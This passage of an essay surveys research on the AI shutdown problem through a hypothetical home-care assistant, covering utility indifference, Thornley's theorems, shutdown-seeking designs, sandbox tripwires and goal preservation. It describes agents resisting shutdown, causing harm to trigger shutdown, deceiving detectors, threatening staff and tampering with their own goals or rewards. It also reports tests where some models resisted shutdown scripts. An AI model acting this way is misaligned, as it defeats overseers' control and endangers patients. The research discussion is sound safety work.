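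The agent can also gain by "managing the news". When the button is pressed, the agent gets a credit equal to what it expects when nobody presses. Suppose that under U_N it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the credit for a press is 10 and the agent expects 10 overall.

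Suppose that half of all months are busy and worth 100 to a home-care agent, and the other half are slow and worth 60. The agent expects 80 on average. If it arranges to trigger the rule in every slow month, which it could do by sending somebody the wrong tablets, it expects 100. Soares and colleagues warn that this incentive might lead an agent without access to its shutdown button to commit itself to destructive acts after any disappointment.

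Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about causes might stop the agent from managing the news. The agent's neglect of its ability to shut down looked harder to fix, because the credit itself causes it. When an action brings the agent a small gain but ruins its ability to shut down, the credit rises to match the gain, so the loss doesn't count against the action. Armstrong's original version avoids this neglect, but the agent then acts as if it held false beliefs and accepts bad bets. Soares and colleagues concluded that no known proposal met all their requirements.

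### Thornley's theorems

Those results concern expected-utility maximisers. Thornley proved three theorems about a wider class of agents.

According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers a press will try to cause one. The theorem rests on six assumptions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers better odds of whatever it prefers, and has no objection to tampering with the button as such. Engineers can be sure that an agent will leave its button alone only if they are sure that it violates at least one of these assumptions.

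The second theorem suggests that useful agents will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, so there are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent prefers more facts to fewer in lives of equal length, it can lack a preference between the two lives in at most 6 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to prevent or cause its own shutdown.

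According to the third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to prevent shutdown. In Thornley's example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, as a useful agent should, will also give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. The agent in the 100-day example is as patient as possible, because it values day 100 as much as day 1.

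Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that the first theorem leaves out the request to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it but drops it when told to. He argues that a request is evidence that something may be badly wrong, and that an agent that respects people's wishes will also be averse to tampering with the button after they have asked it to stop. Thornley argues that engineers can't be confident of instilling such an aversion. Thorstad answers that an agent imperfectly aligned with human wishes can still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

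Thorstad is responding to people who use these theorems to argue that AI could destroy humanity, and his reply has some force against that argument. It is less help to the home-care makers, because their rule has to work when nobody has asked for anything, and the incentive not to know operates before there is any alarm for the agent to respect. Valuing completed exchanges slightly too much is enough to create that incentive, even in an agent that is not indifferent to catastrophe.

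### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's second theorem assumes that an agent with no preference between two options would prefer either one if it were slightly improved. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents that break this assumption. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly the whole life of an agent. A POST-agent prefers some lives to others of the same length, but has no preference between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are.

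People have gaps like this in their preferences too. Someone might pick at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. If pistachio and plain mint had been exactly tied, that person would always have chosen mint with chips over pistachio.

With some further assumptions, Thornley derives a property called neutrality, which means that the agent never pays to make one length of life more likely than another. His example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and can allow a shutdown or resist it:

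| | If it shuts down early | If it shuts down later | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of life. In both cases it ends up with one fewer paperclip if it resists, so it allows the shutdown. The proposal's main attraction is that the makers therefore don't have to get the agent's values right.

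Thornley argues that a competent agent never completely rules out any length of life, so its real choices are between gambles over the same set of lengths, as in the table. The agent does have a preference between those gambles. Thornley offers this as a reply to the worry that an agent with no preference between short and long lives would choose at random, and so resist shutdown half the time.

The argument holds only if resistance leaves the agent worse off. In the 100-day example, a neutral agent would run the check, provided that it saw some chance of an early shutdown either way, because avoiding the check would lose it a day's work. It would skip the check if that saved effort, and it wouldn't spend effort to repair a broken detector. Thornley concentrates on shutdown and sets aside the repair of safety measures, where his proposal does no better than utility indifference.

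*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a post on GreaterWrong, raises another objection. Suppose an agent prefers a good month of running to a poor one, and has no preference between either and a shutdown. It could cause shutdowns in some poor months and prevent equally many in others, and so end up with more good months. The overall chance of a shutdown stays the same, but people no longer decide when it happens. Thornley answers in the comments that this process can only create preferences where the agent had none, so it can't overturn the agent's existing preference against giving something up to resist shutdown. The answer seems sound as long as resisting always requires the agent to give something up.

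Researchers have tried the idea only in very simple settings. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) in gridworlds, small simulated grids where an agent collects coins and can press a button that postpones the end of the game. The training gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing games of the same length. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it does best by choosing a length at random. Cullen and colleagues measured neutrality as

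−Σ Pr(L = l) × log₂ Pr(L = l)

where L is the length of the game and the sum runs over every possible length l. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores about 0.47. They measured usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad objects that an agent can meet this definition of usefulness and still give up a large reward. Suppose a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. A fully neutral agent still chooses the short game half the time, even if the long one offers a thousand times as many coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. In home care, a neutral assistant would make no effort to avoid a server crash, although engineers could prevent the crash instead.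 A language model that serves 200,000 patients is also very different from an agent on a grid, so these results show only that the training method can work.

### Hard constraints

Benavoli and colleagues show why giving obedience an enormous value does not make it a hard constraint. Let γ be the value of obeying a shutdown instruction, and let each day of running be worth 1. If γ is 50, the agent obeys when it would lose 40 days of running but not when it would lose 100. Raising γ to 101 makes it obey in the 100-day case too. But if there is no limit to the number of days or tasks, the gains from disobedience can exceed any finite γ.

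An infinite γ fails too. Infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5, so the agent could no longer distinguish good work from bad. Benavoli and colleagues instead use a lexicographic ranking, which works like alphabetical order. The agent first compares its options by whether they obey the instruction, and uses how much they achieve only to break ties.

They recommend building in this ranking and training only the preferences about tasks. If the training examples don't record whether the person wanted a shutdown at the time, the system learns whichever preference is more common, which for a popular home-care service would be to keep running.

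The makers also have to decide which rule to rank first. Benavoli and colleagues note that a strict rule against killing could stop a robot from driving out for coffee, because any drive might kill someone. A strict rule against harming patients would likewise forbid every reminder. "Shut down when the detector trips" is a better first rule, because it is clear whether the detector has tripped.

But a constraint on obedience doesn't remove the incentive not to know. An agent that skips the check doesn't disobey, so it still compares 99 with 80 and skips it. In the model of the shutdown problem in *Human Control* (2023), the AI system first makes a decision that can influence a person, then decides whether to obey after the person responds. *Human Control* also separates the decision to obey from whether the system and any subagents actually shut down. A constraint on obedience therefore doesn't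 cover the first decision or guarantee the shutdown. The makers could also forbid skipping checks, editing records and misleading the detector, but they would have to define each of these, and Thornley's worry about unanticipated tricks would apply to their list.

Language models have no explicit ranking of priorities for engineers to edit, so developers have to train a priority into them or state it in instructions. Thorstad reviews a test of stated priorities by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Thirteen models worked through maths problems and were told partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Even when told that this instruction took priority over "literally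 any other instruction", Grok 4 resisted 2% of the time.

Benavoli and colleagues add that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, the developer's text that is supposed to take precedence over the user's. But Thorstad cites researchers at Google DeepMind who eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to allow the shutdown, or why it was happening. So some of the models were probably confused about what to do. That is only mildly reassuring, because a wrong dose does a patient just as much harm if the assistant kept running because it was confused.

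A constraint can forbid a system from doing harm or require it to prevent harm, and these create very different incentives. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, uses the narrower kind for its hard constraints, which limit the model's own actions.

The evening shutdown would lead to two hospital admissions. If preventing harm ranks first, the assistant has a reason to stay on to prevent those admissions, and to stop anyone from switching it off. If the constraint only forbids harmful actions, and the makers don't count an orderly shutdown as one, the assistant can always comply by shutting down.

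A ban on doing harm, the narrower constraint, can allow more harm than a duty to prevent it. Suppose the pharmacy's software is about to send five patients the wrong tablets, and the assistant can stop it only by forging a cancellation that leaves a sixth patient without hers. The ban forbids the forgery that a duty to prevent harm would favour, so five people get the wrong tablets. The makers can reduce this problem by requiring the assistant to warn a pharmacist. The ban is still the better choice, because a duty to prevent harm gives the assistant a reason to keep running whenever patients depend on it.

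### A separate mechanism

The makers can also leave the agent's goals unchanged and put the detector and the shutdown mechanism in a separate program. The check then runs every morning regardless of the agent's goals, so this arrangement can work even if the makers got those goals wrong.

The disadvantage of a separate program is that it can read the assistant's orders and messages but has to infer the reasons for them.

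A separate mechanism also doesn't change the agent's incentives. With a compulsory check, the agent in the 100-day example expects to complete 80 days of work instead of 100, so it would give up as many as 20 to make sure the check found nothing. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that has an incentive to resist its creators but can't, because a more intelligent system may find a way to resist.

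How much this matters depends on what the system can do. Thornley mentions MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. People can turn it off whatever its goals, because it has no information about being turned off and no way to prevent it. The home-care assistant is more worrying because it writes some of the records that a detector would read.

The makers could combine a separate mechanism with utility indifference. An indifferent agent would have no reason to spend those 20 days deceiving the check, and engineers could maintain the detector, which such an agent would neglect. The agent could still gain by tripping the rule in slow months, so someone would have to compare the shutdown dates with the assistant's workload.

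## Making shutdown the system's goal instead

A harm-based rule needs a definition of harm, wherever in the system the makers put the rule, and an agent with other goals may have a reason to get around that definition. The makers can avoid needing one by giving the system the goal of being shut down, and arranging its surroundings so that it can shut itself down only by using a dangerous ability, such as hacking. A system that has this ability will use it to turn itself off. Otherwise the system does its work, either because people have promised to shut it down afterwards or because the work is its second priority.

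Simple agents already end their own runs when that improves their results. Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026), a blog post, takes several examples from a list compiled by DeepMind's safety researchers. An agent playing the video game Road Runner killed its character at the end of level 1 to avoid losing in level 2. Another agent died deliberately in Bubble Bobble to move its character instantly to a different spot. Both agents died to do better in the game, not because shutdown was their goal. But the examples suggest that whether an agent seeks or avoids its own end depends on how that end affects its reward.

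### Positive and negative rewards

Martin and colleagues proved a version of this for AIXI and related agents, which are mathematical models of an ideally intelligent learner. Such an agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It dies when the observations and rewards stop, so an action that leads to certain immediate death has a value of 0.

Two of their theorems concern an agent that knows how its environment works and always has some option with a value other than 0:

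- Theorem 7: if no reward is negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death.
- Theorem 8: if every reward is negative and such an action is available, the agent takes one.

Suppose an agent can either shut down now, which is worth 0, or run for three more steps with a reward of 0.5 at each. Running is worth 1.5 in total, so the agent keeps running. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes each step worth −0.5 and running worth −1.5. Shutting down is still worth 0, so the agent shuts down.

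This is surprising because subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change which plan the agent prefers. If two plans both last three steps, both lose 3 points and the better one stays better. But death has no steps, so the subtraction doesn't lower its value. If the designers represented death as three more steps with a reward of 0, the subtraction would lower its value to −3, and the agent would carry on.

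Changing the range of rewards therefore changes how strongly an agent tries to preserve itself, and Martin and colleagues based their tripwire proposal on this. But they point out that their agents are incomputable, meaning no computer could run them, and that real agents may behave differently.

Under the theorems, the agent also has no reason to prefer one way of dying to another. If pressing a button and burning down the data centre both lead to certain immediate death, both have a value of 0. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and say that providing a safe means of self-destruction is a significant design challenge.

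The button would also have to be reliable. Martin and colleagues show that when AIXI survives a risk, it becomes more confident that its environment is safe, because the only evidence to the contrary would be its own death. Suppose a shutdown-seeking agent starts out thinking it equally likely that its button works half the time and that it never works. If it presses the button five times and survives, it will put the chance that the button works at all at 1 in 33, or about 3%, and might then look for another way to get itself shut down.

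### The unfriendly environment

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes the obvious drawback of an agent that seeks to shut itself down: it is fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down instead of working. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, try to make such agents useful by putting obstacles in their way. Their design has two parts:

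- The shutdown goal is the system's only final goal.
- The "unfriendly environment" prevents the system from shutting down until it develops a dangerous capability.

If the makers worry about hacking, they can lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens only for someone who can crack its codes, and offer the system access to the safe in exchange for completing tasks. If they worry about internet access, they can put the shutdown procedure on a website. If they worry about disobedience, they can order the system not to shut down.

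Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits. One is that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing. It could mean that the system's computing use falls below a threshold, and engineers could train the system to pursue shutdown by rewarding it for pressing a shutdown button. The home-care specification, by contrast, needed a list of protected people, a waiver and a baseline, and still missed some harms.

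Even if shutdown is easy to define, training can still produce the wrong goal. Goldstein and Robinson note that the system may come to value pressing the button rather than shutting down, and so disconnect the button to keep pressing it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related failure, in which an agent learns to treat steps towards shutdown as rewarding in themselves and may stay on indefinitely to take more of them. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that negative rewards of the kind Martin and colleagues studied might solve the button problem, since those penalise the agent for as long as it exists.

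The next claimed benefit is that a shutdown-seeking agent has less reason to take extreme measures to make sure it succeeds. An agent that has to make at least 1,000 paperclips can always make more, or recount them, in case it made a mistake. Once an agent has shut down, it can't do anything more. It could still take precautions beforehand, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that seriously trying to overpower people would be riskier for it than pressing the shutdown button.

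The last benefit, which they think may be the biggest, is that the goal serves as a tripwire. If a released system learned to hack, it would open the safe and turn itself off, so nobody would need to monitor its hacking skills directly.

This approach depends on the system really having shutdown as its goal. Slime Mold Time Mold suggests checking by giving the system a chance to shut down and seeing whether it does. But Goldstein and Robinson concede that a dangerous system with some other goal could imitate a safe one until its release. If the test is pressing a shutdown button, such a system has a reason to press it as long as it expects people to turn it back on.

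### Getting people to press the button

Soares and colleagues objected that shutdown-seeking agents would manipulate people into shutting them down, and explored utility indifference partly to avoid this.

Goldstein and Robinson interpret the objection in two ways. The manipulation might hurt people, making the system unsafe, or it might work so often that the system is useless. They treat both as evidence that the environment needs redesigning, and argue that the shutdown goal lets designers fail safely and try again. In their example, a system meant to produce cute pictures of animals produces disturbing ones so that people will turn it off. The designers shut it down and change the next version so that it gains less by misbehaving than by doing the work.

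One way to discourage a system from misbehaving to get shut down sooner is a "slow shutdown". The designers reduce its computing power until it is almost off and can't do anything to speed up its full shutdown, but they don't turn it off completely. Suppose, using invented figures, that a home-care assistant can earn its shutdown by working for 30 days or get it tomorrow by frightening the staff, so it frightens them. If misbehaviour instead leads to a slow shutdown that lasts 60 days, working is the quicker way to be turned off.

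The reply is reasonable for disturbing pictures, which do little harm before someone turns the system off. But a home-care assistant's first attempt at manipulation could be to order a lethal dose. A slow shutdown wouldn't recall an order already sent, and it deters misbehaviour only if staff recognise it. If the assistant can make a deliberately wrong order look like an honest mistake, it gets the fast shutdown.

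In the discussion of *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, a forum post that proposes a similar design, one commenter asks whether the system would bully its operators into shutting it down right away, and another replies that this would be a relatively benign failure. Whether it is benign depends on how the system bullies them. A system with an ordinary goal, such as making paperclips, takes a risk when it threatens people, because they may respond by turning it off. If shutdown is the goal, turning the system off achieves it. The system also has a reason to do serious damage, because people will then act faster to stop it.

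Goldstein and Robinson say the manipulation objection would be decisive only if someone showed that no effective unfriendly environment is possible. That may be a fair standard for a research programme, but a company that wants to put such a system in charge of medicines should show that its own environment works.

They also suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only during development. Once designers had tested the process on these agents, they could build systems with other goals for public use. The released systems would have no reason to manipulate people into turning them off, but they would also lose the tripwire.

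An agent can try to bring about its own shutdown without manipulating anyone. Thorstad omits the usual ban on causing shutdown requests from his version of the shutdown problem, because it may be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. An assistant that reports a fault in its own orders is doing something similar, and its makers should want it to. But a shutdown-seeking assistant also has a reason to report faults that don't exist, or to create real ones.

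### Staying off

Any sensible shutdown procedure lets people restart the system once they have found and fixed the fault. If the system's goal is to be shut down, a restart could undo its success.

*Self-shutdown AI*, an entry in an alignment contest, proposes telling a boxed system to get itself shut down as soon as possible. The system can do this by solving a protein design problem or, if it escapes onto the internet, by sending a single request to a certain address. The author argues that an escaped system would have no reason to gather resources because the request is so easy to send. A commenter objects that the system might try to prevent later versions from being activated. He compares it to a "useless box", a toy that only switches itself off, that also destroys anything capable of rebuilding it. A comment on *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* goes further, suggesting that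 the system could arrange for the death of everyone who might turn it back on.

Goldstein and Robinson distinguish agents that seek temporary shutdown from those that seek permanent shutdown. They worry more about the temporary kind, which might set up defences before shutting down so that nobody could disable it permanently. Slime Mold Time Mold has the same concern about a system that wants to sleep, which might sterilise the universe to avoid being woken. But agents that seek permanent shutdown have a reason to prevent a restart, so the distinction doesn't remove the problem.

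The makers could define the goal more narrowly, so that it is complete as soon as computing power falls below the threshold during the current run. Nothing that happened later, including a restart, would count. This seems the best definition for a service that is meant to be restarted, but training might not produce exactly this goal. Goldstein and Robinson warn that a system might instead learn to shut down as many times as possible, which would give it a reason to arrange its own restarts. It might also treat all its copies as part of itself and try to destroy them.

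### Conitzer's two enclosures

Conitzer adds more structure to the unfriendly environment by placing the system inside two nested sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, and the outer one is as hard and slow to escape as the designers can make it. A simple, fast and reliable shutdown button lies between them. The system communicates with people through a restricted interface, which might allow only text messages.

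The system's primary goal is to break out of the inner sandbox and shut down by pressing the button. If it fails, its secondary goal is to be helpful through the interface. Conitzer combines pressing the button and shutting down in one goal because a system that only had to press the button might find a way to press it and keep running, and one that only had to shut down might do so by blowing up the world.

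For every dangerous capability, the designers have to build a quick way out of the inner sandbox that a system with that capability can use. To catch a system that gains unrestricted web access, for example, they could set up a public website that opens the inner sandbox as soon as anyone visits it. To catch one that is good at manipulation, they could include puzzles about what people think and intend. Solving the puzzles must be easier than manipulating a person.

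Conitzer describes a system by a list of scores, one for each capability. His Assumption 1 says that for every dangerous list c, there is a list a, lower on every score, such that:

- (a) a system with the scores in a, or higher ones, can break out of the inner sandbox;
- (b) developers will at some point test a system with a list b that lies between a and c, and will finish testing it before they try anything stronger;
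- (c) that system will immediately break out and press the button;
- (d) the developers will then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

Conitzer's Informal Theorem 1 states that under these assumptions nobody ever creates a system with a dangerous list c. If somebody did, by (a) and (b) they must already have tested a weaker system that could break out. By (c) that system pressed the button, and by (d) the developers stopped there. The proof is simple because the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. He acknowledges this and offers the theorem to show how much has to go right.

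Part (a) requires designers to anticipate every dangerous capability. Suppose they score hacking and persuasion from 0 to 10, consider a score of 8 or higher dangerous on either scale, and build one exit that opens at a hacking score of 5. A system that scores 3 for hacking and 9 for persuasion is dangerous but stays inside. A second exit that opened at a persuasion score of 5 would catch it, but only if the designers had thought to build one.

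In home care, part (a) also has the opposite problem. The assistant's job includes persuading reluctant people to take their tablets, so if a modest level of persuasion were enough to open the exit, the assistant would shut down on its first day. The website is even easier to trigger, because an assistant that writes to 600,000 people could put the address in a reminder and someone would open it. *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* raises the possibility that every candidate puzzle is either so easy that any useful system can solve it, or so hard that a system becomes dangerous before it can solve it.

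Part (b) rules out sudden jumps. If successive systems score 4, 6 and 8 for hacking, the exit at 5 catches the second one, but if the scores go from 4 to 9, the first system to leave the inner sandbox is already dangerous. New tools can cause such a jump without a new model, so the developers should repeat the test whenever they add a tool.

Part (c) is doubtful because instructions are only one influence on a language model's behavior. Conitzer imagines a system that earlier training has taught to complete every objective. If it were told to shut down quickly and, failing that, to be helpful, it might postpone the shutdown until it had been as helpful as possible. Grok 4 sometimes resisted shutdown in tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which gives this doubt some support.

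Conitzer also considers a more exotic failure, in which a system stays on to help similar systems shut down. It would do this because, if it helps them, systems that reason the same way will probably help it. He admits this may seem fanciful, but says the design is meant for systems whose reasoning people are likely to misjudge.

Part (d) depends on what people do after a shutdown. The developers might strengthen the inner sandbox and turn the system back on, and competitors might do the same until one of their systems was strong enough to break out of the outer sandbox. Conitzer accepts that a restart could make sense if the developers had studied the event and learned something that made them comfortable with restarting. If they only make the inner sandbox harder to escape, the failsafe was pointless. The home-care company faces a similar temptation to raise its alarm limit after each shutdown.

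### Dependence and wasted effort

A system that shuts down late can cause a different problem. Conitzer imagines a powerful system that works for so long that people come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival, and then discovers how to shut itself down. The developers might go back to an earlier version, but if the system learned the method from a widely publicised discovery, earlier versions may be able to use it too. He therefore recommends puzzles that a system either solves immediately or never solves.

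The home-care assistant could fail in this way just before the evening reminders. A system whose goal is to shut down as soon as it can won't wait for the nurses to take over, so the makers would need the alarms and the handover procedure whichever design they chose.

Conitzer also has a practical worry that the system will spend all its time looking for ways to get shut down. He thinks designers can make it optimal for the system to give up after a short while. Suppose shutdown is worth as much to the assistant as 1,000 hours of work (another invented figure). An hour of searching with a 1% chance of success is then worth 10 hours of work, so the assistant searches. Once an hour's search has less than a 0.1% chance of success, the assistant does better to work.

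The assistant will give up searching for a way to shut itself down and turn to its work only if shutdown has a limited value. If shutdown strictly outranks the work, the assistant keeps searching as long as there is any chance of success. But if the value is limited, an assistant that found a way to shut down could finish its remaining work first, so the designers would have to make a late shutdown worth much less than an early one. Promising shutdown in return for work avoids some of these problems, since working then also leads to shutdown, but the assistant has to believe the promise.

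Conitzer regards the goal as a failsafe to add to other safety methods. He can't prove that adding it never makes things worse, because an unrestrained system might happen to be good for people. In home care, it could make things worse in a more ordinary way, by giving an assistant a reason to alarm its operators when it had none before.

### What the design does for patients

The rival design avoids defining harm because it doesn't respond to harm. An assistant that orders 10 mg of heart medicine from an outdated record needs no unusual ability to do so. It could send wrong doses for years without getting any closer to the shutdown button. The two designs would treat three of the home-care cases as follows:

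| Case | Shutdown goal with capability exits | Harm-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant orders wrong doses from an outdated record | Keeps running | Shuts down if someone confirms that an order put a patient in hospital |
| Daughters gradually stop ringing their fathers | Keeps running | Shuts down if contact falls across all patients |
| The assistant learns to hack but has harmed nobody | Shuts down | Keeps running |

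The last row describes a real advantage. A harm-based rule whose detector reads the assistant's records is least reliable when the assistant can alter those records. A capability exit could stop the assistant before it altered them, so there is a case for using both.

Simply combining a shutdown goal with the harm-based rule would be dangerous. If one hospital admission is enough to trigger the rule, the assistant could achieve its goal through a wrong dose that puts someone in hospital. It would therefore have a reason to cause harm for the morning check to detect, even though it would have no reason to skip the check.

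The makers could adapt the slow shutdown to avoid this. When the harm-based rule trips, a separate mechanism would immediately revoke the assistant's permission to send messages and place orders, but leave its program running idle for 60 days. For patients, the assistant would have stopped. For the assistant, harming a patient would be a slower route to shutdown than 30 days of work. Staff would have to resist the urge to turn it off early, and the makers would have to be sure that an idle program could do nothing. (If such systems can suffer, keeping one on when it wants to be off may be cruel. A commenter on *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* objects to creating a mind that wishes not to exist at all.)

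Goldstein and Robinson's two-step method is a safer combination. Before launch, the makers could give a copy of the assistant the goal of shutting down and run it in a sealed imitation of the service with invented patients. If the copy reached the shutdown button by altering its records or guessing a password, they would know the model was too capable to run next to a detector that relied on those records. The version that served real patients would have no shutdown goal, so it would have no reason to hurt anyone in order to be turned off. A separate program would use a harm-based rule to check for wrong doses. The makers would have to repeat the sealed test after every update, and a pass would be weak evidence of safety, because the copy might not have tried every route the working assistant could find.

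## Whether the rule survives self-modification

The makers have to repeat their tests after every update because an update can change whether the assistant still obeys its self-termination rule. Most updates come from engineers, but a capable system may also change itself. Four kinds of change can disable the rule:

- Editing code or tools: the assistant rewrites the program that places its orders and leaves out the step that shows each order to the detector.
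- Further training: the makers train the model on last month's exchanges, and it becomes less likely to stop when it should.
- Making successors: the assistant starts a helper that has no shutdown mechanism.
- Changing concepts: the assistant begins to describe the world in new terms, and the words of the trip condition no longer refer to anything.

### Why an agent tends to keep its goals

An agent that can rewrite its own goals uses its current goals to decide whether to do so. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that almost all goal-directed systems will therefore protect their goals from change. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. It would then work against what it used to value, and if it can foresee this, it has a reason to refuse the change. An agent can resist even a harmless addition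 to its goals. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot refuses to take up checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

This argument can work for or against a self-termination rule, because an agent tends to keep a rule that it values enough and to drop one that only obstructs its goals. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rule shuts the assistant down for three days a year, so that it misses 3,000,000 exchanges, and that the assistant has found a way to delete the rule. If it values only completed exchanges, it deletes the rule to gain them. If it also values preventing the harm that the rule prevents, as much as it values 5,000,000 exchanges, deleting the rule would leave it worse off by the equivalent of 2,000,000 exchanges, so it keeps the rule.

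A ban on self-modification doesn't help much, because an agent with something to gain from changing itself will look for ways around it. Omohundro considers a system with a built-in revulsion at changing its own code. It could build a second program to do the modified computations, or add a layer of instructions on top of its code and change only that layer. The home-care assistant could do something similar without any programming, by writing notes to itself in patients' records and following them the next day.

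Omohundro allows three exceptions to goal preservation. An agent might have a goal that refers to its own stored goals, or might delete part of a very long list of goals to save storage. The third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, matters most here. An agent may gain by adopting a goal of retaliating against anyone who harms it and making that goal known to them. If a shutdown would hinder its other goals, the agent could threaten the staff in this way. The threat wouldn't deter an automatic mechanism, which is an advantage over a switch that people press, but it might deter the engineers who maintain the mechanism.

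Self-Aware Systems adds that an agent may accept new goals if the likely alternative is worse, such as being shut down. The makers could therefore offer the assistant a choice between accepting a revised rule and being taken out of service. If the revision really changed the assistant's goals, the assistant would have no reason to reverse it later. But the offer would also give the assistant a reason to pretend that a failed revision had worked.

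### Three agents and one edit

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics. At each step, their agent chooses an action in the world together with a change to itself. The change can be a new utility function or a new policy, meaning a full set of instructions for what to do in every situation. The value of choice a after history h has the form

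Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γ × V(h′)]

Here h′ is the history after the choice and its immediate result, u is the utility of that history, V is the value of everything that follows, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count less. A designer still has to decide whether u is the agent's current utility function or the one it is about to adopt, and whether to calculate V from how the agent behaves now or from how its modified version would behave.

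Everitt and colleagues distinguish three types of agent by these decisions. Suppose an assistant gets 1 point for each of the next 100 days on which it harms nobody, with no discount for later days, and expects 90 such days. It can edit its goals so that every day counts as harmless. After the edit it would stop taking care, and only 50 days would really be harmless. The three types value the edit like this:

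| Agent | Goals it uses to judge the future | Behaviour it assumes after the edit | Value of editing | Value of not editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The edited ones | As before | 100 | 90 |
| Ignorant | The present ones | As before | 90 | 90 |
| Realistic | The present ones | Careless | 50 | 90 |

The hedonistic agent makes the edit, and would do so even if it foresaw its own carelessness, because the edited goals give every day the highest score. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an edit is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface for a reward of up to 1 per step. It finds a bug that lets it submit a command instead of a move, and uses the command to set its utility to 1 whatever happens. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the edit is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest total possible.

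Once it has a perfect score, the agent might have no preference about whether it keeps running, or its only goal might be to keep running so that it can keep that score. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent with that goal could be hard to shut down, but they leave open which outcome to expect.

The ignorant agent is indifferent to the edit because it doesn't take into account that the edit would change its behaviour. It could disable its rule by accident, for example by deleting the detector's feed of orders while clearing out old files.

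The realistic agent refuses the edit. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with the best policy for its initial goals, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by those goals. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves an earlier version of the result for agents that modify themselves only if they strictly gain by it. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition, so their theorem also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

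The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each change would do to it, which is a strong assumption for a real system. It also covers only changes to the agent itself. The chess player might keep its goals but tamper with the program that reports its wins. A realistic assistant could likewise keep its self-termination rule but feed the detector false records.

An agent that protects its goals also protects any mistakes in them. If the makers find that they set an alarm limit too high, a realistic agent that values the old limit will resist the correction. Everitt and colleagues point out that it may also modify itself to stop learning what people want, or to stop exploring, if either seems like a loss under its initial goals. Building the rule into the agent's goals therefore makes the rule last, but the makers need to get it right the first time.

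### Agents that disable themselves or cling to their code

An agent can protect its goals and still give up its abilities. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) introduced a thought experiment called the Simpleton Gambit, in which someone offers an agent an extremely high reward for making itself unable to do anything except some default action (LessWrong, *Simpleton Gambit*). An agent that maximises utility accepts, and if the offer is false, it has disabled itself for very little reward. This would make a poor shutdown mechanism for home care, since anyone who could forge the offer could turn the assistant off just before the evening reminders.

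Ring and Orseau also described the opposite danger in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They gave agents a "delusion box", a device for altering their own inputs, and placed them in environments that could rewrite the agents' code. An agent that learns from rewards uses the box to set its reward to the maximum. It then has nothing left to gain, but it could still lose the code that keeps the reward there. In a simplified case where the agent can have only two possible programs, they argue that its best behaviour is identical to that of an agent whose sole task is to preserve its own code. Such an agent would treat an engineer who comes to repair its self-termination rule as a threat.

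Ring and Orseau compare four kinds of agent, and only the one that seeks knowledge consistently behaves as its designers intended, because false inputs would teach it nothing about the world. The agents are idealised ones that no computer could run, and Ring and Orseau present most of their arguments as less than rigorous proofs. The arguments still give the makers a reason not to reward the assistant for a number it could learn to change.

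### Passing the rule to successors

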